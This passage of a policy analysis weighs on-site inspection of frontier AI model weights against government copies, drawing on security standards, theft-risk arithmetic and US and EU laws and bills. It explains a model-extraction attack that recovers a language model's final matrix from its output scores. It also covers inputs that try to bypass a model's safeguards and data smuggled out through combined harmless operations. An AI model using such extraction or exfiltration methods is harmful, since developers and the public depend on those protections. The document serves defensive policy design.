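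The matrix rates what people can do with a model, not where the model is, so it can't settle the argument over custody. An inspector who reads weights on the developer's machine belongs in the same row as an agency that has taken a copy. The study's suggested controls are more useful here. Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting against theft with trusted execution environments (TEEs) and workspaces that don't allow exports, and they make the developer responsible for both. After a transfer, the developer would depend on the agency having equally good controls.

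### An inspector inside a weight enclave

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels and said that nobody could yet reach the highest, Security Level 5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which proposes weight enclaves, is named after that level. The group behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

Under the draft, a developer can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly by network, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run inside an enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave, regardless of what the software does. People without the highest internal clearance need a constant escort, and even those with it can't be inside alone.

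Inspectors could work under most of these rules, since they can accept an escort and their results are usually small, but two of the rules would hinder their work.

The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so the developer would have to test and sign the code for each experiment, which would make exploratory work very slow. A toolkit approved in advance would help, as it would in remote inspection, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that someone can smuggle data out by combining operations that are individually harmless. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this, so reviewers would have to consider what the tools can do together and rely on the hardware limit for anything they missed.

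The developer must also screen all data from outside for attacks on its AI systems, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. An inspector's test questions may consist entirely of such attempts, so the screening software would quarantine them. One of the developer's staff might then have to read them. If the questions were classified, that person would need a government clearance, or the inspectors would need an exemption from screening. An exemption would add attack surface, because a spy posing as an inspector could use it too.

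The draft doesn't rule out a government copy. An agency could build an enclave to the same standard and receive the weights on an encrypted drive, but it would then have to pay for and maintain a second set of vetted staff, shielded rooms and special hardware.

### Carrying the weights out at 10 megabytes a day

A limit on outgoing data is so useful because weights are far larger than most inspection results. For example, if a model has 2 terabytes of weights and inspectors may take away 10 megabytes of approved results a day, they would need 200,000 days, or about 550 years, to remove the full set, even if they filled the whole allowance with stolen weights every day. Someone who stole a drive containing a copy would get all the weights at once.

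Even if a thief compressed each weight from 16 bits to 4, which would somewhat reduce the model's quality, the theft would still take 137 years. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, and it works equally well against inspectors, employees and malware.

The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they didn't work and would seriously disrupt legitimate uses. Both sides could be right about different systems. A popular service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights in this example. A daily cap high enough to allow that traffic would barely slow a thief. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. An inspection easily meets that condition,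 but a busy commercial service may not.

### Small leaks that matter

The 550-year figure covers only theft of the full weights, and some valuable secrets are much smaller. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, so more than 300,000 fit in 10 megabytes. RAND makes a similar point about attacks that pick up signals from a computer's electricity use or radio emissions. Many experts think the weights are too large to steal that way, but a key is small enough. If an outside company hosts a remote inspection, a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from its servers needs only the key to read them. The inspectors' programs should therefore never run where they could read the key.

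Part of a model can also leak through its outputs. According to RAND, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models in 2024 using only ordinary customer access.

The attack relies on the last step of a language model's calculation, which multiplies its internal state by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Suppose the internal state has 16,384 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every list of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 16,384 lists, which are the columns of the matrix. An attacker who collects slightly more than 16,384 lists of scores can work out the size of the internal state and recover the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

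At two bytes per score, the attacker would need about 3.3 gigabytes of data, which would take nearly 11 months to remove at 10 megabytes a day. The attacker would then have less than 0.2% of the weights in a 2-terabyte model. A competitor would learn something about the model's design from them but couldn't run it. The developer can prevent this attack, with little effect on the inspection, by refusing to release complete lists of scores.

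Distillation, which means training a new model to imitate another model's answers, doesn't require the weights. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through mass querying. An inspector who took away 10 megabytes of text a day for 30 days would have about 75 million tokens, which might help train an imitation in a narrow subject. But if the model is already on sale, customers receive far more text than that every day, so inspection adds very little to the risk. It adds more for an unreleased model, or for a version without safeguards whose answers the public can't buy.

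The most valuable small secrets may be the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect them. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. An outsider who learned a year's worth of them could reach the same performance with nearly two-thirds less computing power. The techniques can also leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which limits on outgoing data can't prevent.

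Inspection on the premises may be riskier than a copy for the secrecy of the developer's techniques. Inspectors who interview engineers and sit among them for weeks will hear about techniques that aren't obvious from the weights. A government laboratory with only a copy of the weights would learn less, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. The developer can reduce the risk by giving inspectors a separate room and arranging interviews around specific questions. But an inspector looking for an undeclared training run needs to talk to people freely, so a useful inspection will involve some exposure.

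### How a second site changes the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and a 2% chance of stealing a copy held at a government site. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%. If the government instead inspects the weights in place, adding a 0.3% risk, the total is 5.3%.

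In this example, the government site is much safer than the developer's, but it still adds to the total risk of theft because the developer keeps its own copies. Over the seven years that S. 2938's programme would run, the chance of at least one theft would be about 30% with no government access, 32% with inspection and 39% with a copy.

The two risks may not be independent, because both sites might use the same chips or software, and one newly discovered flaw could then expose both sites. This makes little difference to the total risk for one model. The total would stay at 5% if every successful attack on the government site happened in a year when the developer also lost the weights, and it would be 7% if the two never happened in the same year. The government copy therefore adds between zero and two percentage points, however the risks are related.

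Copying makes a much bigger difference when one site holds several companies' models. If five developers each face a 5% annual risk of theft, and the risks are independent, the chance that thieves steal all five models in the same year is about 3 in 10 million. If a government vault holds copies of all five and one break-in exposes everything, the chance is about 2%. The first figure is too low, because an attacker who can rob one developer can probably rob another. But collecting the country's best models in one building would also make it an exceptional target, so the second figure might soon rise. An agency that wants copies should at least keep them on separate systems with separate keys.

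The 0.3% figure for inspection is the most open to challenge. It might be reasonable for three inspectors who use the developer's machines for two weeks. It would be much too low if a hundred officials had permanent accounts, or if the developer ran the officials' code without reading it. Once inspection adds as much risk as a separate site would, it has no security advantage over taking a copy. A law that gave inspectors broad access and ignored how they used it could create more risk than keeping a copy in one well-run vault.

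In all these examples, most of the theft risk comes from the developer. If better security cut the developer's yearly risk from 5% to 3%, the total yearly risk would be 4.9% with a government copy and 3.3% with inspection. A copy with the more secure developer would therefore be safer than inspection with the less secure one, whose own risk is already 5%. Anyone who opposes transfers because of theft should care at least as much about how well the developer guards the original.

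### Could a classified facility be safer?

A government could probably guard a copy better than the developer guards its own. The developer has to serve customers over the internet at all hours, whereas an agency that only wants to test the model can keep it on an isolated network in a guarded building. In 2024 RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. For its highest security level, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence.

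Governments also have tools that companies lack. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the best private approximation of government clearances, but aren't sure it is good enough. Government bodies and their contractors can use encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires.

Developers may also underinvest in security when nobody makes them do more. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) question whether self-regulation is adequate, because companies face competitive pressure and their approaches are inconsistent. They studied seven US security schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies behind those schemes set them up because they believed market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards.

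Classified networks are not always fully isolated. One expert told RAND that automated tests on such networks detected unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year. RAND cites 17 families of malware, found over 15 years, that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. Its examples of past security failures include breaches at several US intelligence agencies and the Office of Personnel Management, and the theft of a laptop with data on 17.5 million veterans and service members.

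A safer government site lowers the total risk only if the developer moves the weights there and deletes its own copies. In the example, the yearly risk would then fall from 5% to 2%. A developer could conceivably agree to this for a dangerous model that it didn't plan to sell, and let its researchers work at the government site, but it could hardly do so for a model that millions of customers use.

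The government can instead help the developer improve its own security. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI companies more access to government help with vetting staff and with penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. They expect such voluntary cooperation to improve security only in some areas. They think compulsory standards would achieve the most but also burden the industry the most. Either approach would protect the original weights, which taking a copy does not do.

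Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often thieves succeed at developers' sites and at government sites. RAND's feasibility scores and RUSI's ratings are expert opinion, and governments and companies have reasons to keep their breaches secret. Before any transfer, an agency could have the same penetration testers attack both sites under the same rules and for the same amount of time. A few such tests wouldn't produce a reliable estimate of the yearly chance of theft, but they could reveal that the agency's site was easier to steal from.

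## Laws that compel inspection without taking a copy

Since 1998, a US tax law (26 U.S.C. 7612) has limited when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can demand the source code of tax and accounting software. When the IRS does get access, it can examine the code but normally can't remove it from the owner's place of business.

### Tax software

A company's tax return may depend on a program that another firm wrote. The IRS can demand that program's source code only if it can't check the return from the taxpayer's records or by running the program on the taxpayer's data. It must also identify the part of the code it needs and determine that its need outweighs the risk of exposing trade secrets. If the IRS goes to court to enforce the demand, any party can ask for a hearing on whether the IRS met these conditions.

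If the IRS needs the working program and its data, formally requests them and receives nothing for 180 days, the first two conditions count as met, so the owner can't delay indefinitely.

These limits don't apply to investigations of tax offences, or to code that a company developed mainly for its own use. An AI law shouldn't include the second exception, because a developer's most capable model may be one that only its employees use.

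Once the IRS has access, it must follow strict rules on handling the code:

- It tells the owner in advance who will see the software.
- It can't remove source code from the owner's premises unless the owner agrees or a court orders it. The owner has to supply the equipment for working there.
- It makes only the copies it needs for the analysis, numbers them, and certifies that there are no others.
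- It uses the software only for that taxpayer's case and for inquiries into tax offences.
- At the end, it returns the software and deletes any copies from its drives. Everyone who had access certifies, under penalty of perjury, that they kept nothing.
- Outside experts agree not to disclose the software or to help develop similar software for two years.

Deliberately disclosing the software in breach of these rules is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum fine is only $5,000, so the prison term is the main deterrent, though it would probably deter a careless or greedy official more than a foreign spy.

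AI weights are harder to fit into this scheme. The IRS can often learn enough by running the program that customers buy, while the source code stays secret. With an AI model, the weights are both the secret and the part that has to run, so an agency can't take a working copy without taking the secret too. The closest equivalent is to test the model through an interface first, and to inspect the weights on the developer's premises if that isn't enough.

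### Trading algorithms

A later attempt to give regulators access to source code failed. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed Regulation AT ("automated trading"). A faulty trading program can place thousands of bad orders before anyone notices, and the CFTC wanted to reconstruct what had happened in such cases. Firms would have had to keep their source code, including past versions, and make it available to the CFTC and the Justice Department on the same terms as ordinary business records, without a subpoena.

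A trading firm's code can reveal its strategy, and a rival who read it could copy that strategy or trade against it. Firms objected that a government collection of such code would attract thieves. The theft of millions of personnel records from the US government, which had come to light that summer, supported their concern. CFTC commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo also objected that without a subpoena, firms would lose their usual chance to contest a demand.

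In November 2016 the CFTC revised the plan so that staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve. Giancarlo voted against this too, because a special call still bypassed the subpoena process. The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020. Later that year it adopted broad principles that make exchanges responsible for limiting disruption from electronic trading, but no rule on access to source code.

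The firms won the main argument, since they never had to open their source code to routine inspection. The CFTC kept its existing power to subpoena code in an investigation, but it didn't get quick access or a special duty on firms to preserve their code. A rule like the one in the tax code, which keeps source code on the firm's premises, would have answered much of the objection about theft, but not Giancarlo's objection about who could stop an unreasonable demand. An AI inspection law needs to address both objections.

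### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to check that the provider is obeying the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access through APIs, which are interfaces that let one program send requests to another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

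The list doesn't mention weights. "Further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover inspecting weights on the provider's machines, but a provider could reply that legislators who named source code would also have named weights if they had wanted them. The word "access" also suits inspection in place better than delivery of a copy. On this point Article 92 is more favourable to developers than S. 2938, which would require them to provide weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

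When the Commission requests access, it must give its reasons, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines. Before making the request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its testing and safeguards. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

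Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to request only data they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. Those duties would apply to a copy of the weights, but they don't prevent the Commission from requesting one. Article 92 leaves the practical arrangements for evaluations to implementing rules, so a firm promise to inspect weights only in the provider's custody would have to come from those rules. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on August 2, 2026, so there is very little practice to learn from.

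The Act sets stricter conditions on access to source code for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 74, national authorities can see that code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after testing and documents have proved insufficient. Article 92 does not require regulators to try an interface before they request source code.

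### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed U.S. access clauses of 2026 are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that relies on private inspectors. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's July text creates two kinds of outside review.

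The first is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It applies to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Auditors get "timely access" to the materials, records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer can restrict their note-taking, forbid them to copy or remove anything, and require them to work on its premises. If it imposed these conditions, auditors could inspect the weights only on site and could not take a copy.

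The second is continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department would license. It applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Verifiers judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, and report at least every six months. They have a similar right of access, but the developer's security rules must be "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". The clause doesn't mention copying or work on the premises.

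A developer could still ban verifiers from copying its weights, because the weights are among its most valuable trade secrets. But a verifier that wanted to use its own computers, for instance, could argue that a complete ban was broader than necessary. The bill has no quick way to settle that dispute. The verifier would have to describe the restriction in its report, and the attorney general could sue the developer for up to $1 million a day.

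The bill's June draft, called the Great American AI Act, may have been more generous to developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it let developers impose "access limitations" as well as security protocols on verifiers. The draft also ordered a federal study of whether existing protections for model weights were sufficient, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The July bill does not include this study, although a government considering collecting weights should want its findings.

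Neither access clause in the FRONTIER Act names weights, though "systems" and "all other information reasonably necessary" are broad enough to include them. Another clause does name them. It stops states from requiring developers to give auditors access to "model weights, training data, source code" and other technical materials. A developer's lawyers would cite this difference to argue that the access clauses don't cover weights. Congress could settle the question by adding "model weights" to the federal access clauses.

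The July text gives government officials no right to inspect a model themselves. They can order an extra assessment, for example after a safety incident or to reproduce an earlier finding, and can ask the developer and the verifier for the full report and its "supporting materials". Those materials might include activations or a fine-tuned version of the model if the verifier had saved them, so the government could obtain part or all of a model this way.

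The bill makes this more likely by requiring developers and verifiers to keep supporting materials for at least five years. That rule is sensible for interview notes and test scores but bad for weights, because a verifier that fine-tuned ten versions of a model might have to keep all ten, when it would be safest to delete them at the end of the inspection.

The bill protects weights in other ways. Developers must include the security of their unpublished weights in their safety frameworks, and must report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours. If a developer had good reason to believe that an auditor had secretly copied a model, it would have to report this. The Commerce Department must also make rules for handling sensitive information securely. But the bill sets no security standard for how auditors or officials might store a copy of the weights.

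Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, but no longer overrides stronger state laws. The revised bill therefore might not stop a state from demanding copies of weights, and a developer could face such demands from several governments.

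### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. One is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing.

Under a licensing law, an agency that can refuse approval doesn't need a separate power to seize weights, since it can wait until the developer shows it enough. That gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate with inspections in its own building. But the agency could also require a copy as a condition of approval, and a company that had spent billions on a model might give in. The law should therefore forbid the agency from setting that condition, except through the procedure for transfers.

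The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2.

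Evaluators who work inside the company are well placed for on-site inspection, but this doesn't give them a right to open the weights or prevent an official from asking to take a copy away. Of OpenAI's first four embedded assessors, only Goodfire clearly has permission to look at activations. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises "strong government oversight and due process" but doesn't describe what evaluators could open or copy. Hashim and colleagues don't describe rules on weights, copying or storage for either December bill. Those rules would determine whether the SAFE AI Act's evaluators were more like METR's team at Anthropic or the recipients of weights under S. 2938.

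The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing agency, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources they put into developing them. This gives evaluators a good reason to stay on the premises, because checking compliance would require the kind of internal records that METR reviewed at Anthropic. A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including how much work AI completes without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

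Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its sponsors are still asking for comments, so they have time to add the missing clauses.

### Clauses for an inspection law

The clauses below, adapted from the laws and proposals above, would make inspection the default and taking a copy the exception. More of them come from section 7612 than from any AI bill.

| Clause | Rule | Drawn from |
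| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Officials inspect weights on the developer's premises, or in protected hardware that both sides accept. The developer supplies the equipment. | Section 7612 |
| Form of access | The law names weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. Officials use the least intrusive form that will answer their question. | Articles 74 and 92, and the gap in the FRONTIER Act |
| Copying | Officials make only the working copies that a test needs, on the inspection machines, and log each one. | Section 7612 and the FRONTIER Act's audit clause |
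| Output review | The developer can block the export of weights or trade secrets, but not of findings. Inspectors report every restriction. | The FRONTIER Act, with additions |
| Deletion | Officials delete working copies when the inspection ends, and certify it under penalty of perjury. They keep results and logs. | Section 7612 and Article 78 |
| Appeal | A neutral decision-maker settles disputes within days. | Section 7612, Regulation AT and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders |
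| Trigger for transfer | A court can order a copy if inspection can't answer a specific question and the need outweighs the risk of theft. | Section 7612 |

A rule that officials must start with the least intrusive form of access could cause long delays. A developer might insist on months of interface testing before it let inspectors see any activations. The law should let inspectors go straight to the weights if they can explain why prompts wouldn't be enough, as they often could when looking for a backdoor. It also needs a much shorter deadline than the tax code's 180 days, because the developer might replace the model twice in that time.

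The examples offer the least help on how to review what inspectors take away. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer restrict what auditors write down and remove, but doesn't distinguish model weights from test scores that would merely embarrass the developer. An AI law should let the developer object only to material that would reveal its weights, its technical secrets or its customers' data. If the inspectors dispute an objection, a cleared technical reviewer could examine the file on the premises and decide within two working days.

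Inspectors can delete a fine-tuned model and still repeat the experiment if they keep the hash of the original weights, the training examples, the code, the settings and the random numbers, and the developer keeps the original weights. A five-year retention rule could cover both the inspectors' records and the developer's weights. If someone challenged the result, inspectors could return and train the model again. Rounding differences might change the new weights slightly, but the test scores should be close to the original ones.

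In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest records to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to get a neutral decision before facing a penalty for refusing. Courts allow inspections with fewer protections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but Congress shouldn't assume AI would count as one.

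The FRONTIER Act's procedure for appealing emergency orders is a useful starting point, but it is too slow for inspections. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide. The process can therefore take up to 40 days, while the June 2026 executive order gives the government at most 30 days with a new model. An inspection law could allow two days for the objection and five for the decision, and pause the testing period until the decision is made. Someone outside the agency seeking access should make that decision, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the secretary who issued the emergency order also decides the appeal.

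An inspection could continue during a court appeal, because inspectors who look at activations on the developer's machines do little lasting harm if the court later rules against them. Nobody can reliably reverse a transfer of the weights, so an appeal should suspend it automatically unless the government convinces a judge that waiting would be more dangerous.

The tax code's three conditions work well for a test that needs the nuclear archive at Los Alamos. Officials can't run that test while the model stays in the developer's custody, because the archive has to stay at the laboratory. They can also name the one version of the model they need. A judge could then weigh the value of the test against the risk of theft, and might reasonably approve transferring that version to the laboratory.

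An agency that only wanted to repeat its usual tests every month would fail the first condition, because it could run them by remote inspection. An agency that found it inconvenient to work at the developer's building would also fail.

If a developer refuses to let officials inspect the weights, daily fines and a ban on release would put more useful pressure on the company than a demand for a copy. A developer willing to obstruct an inspection might also hand over the wrong file. Taking a copy makes more sense if the developer is about to go bankrupt or lose control of its systems, and officials need to preserve a dangerous model as evidence.

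A transfer order should also name the people who may use the copy, limit them to the approved tests, and bar other agencies from borrowing it. Before the weights leave, independent testers should confirm that the government's site is at least as hard to break into as the developer's. A developer whose weights leaked from a compelled copy might sue the government for compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property.
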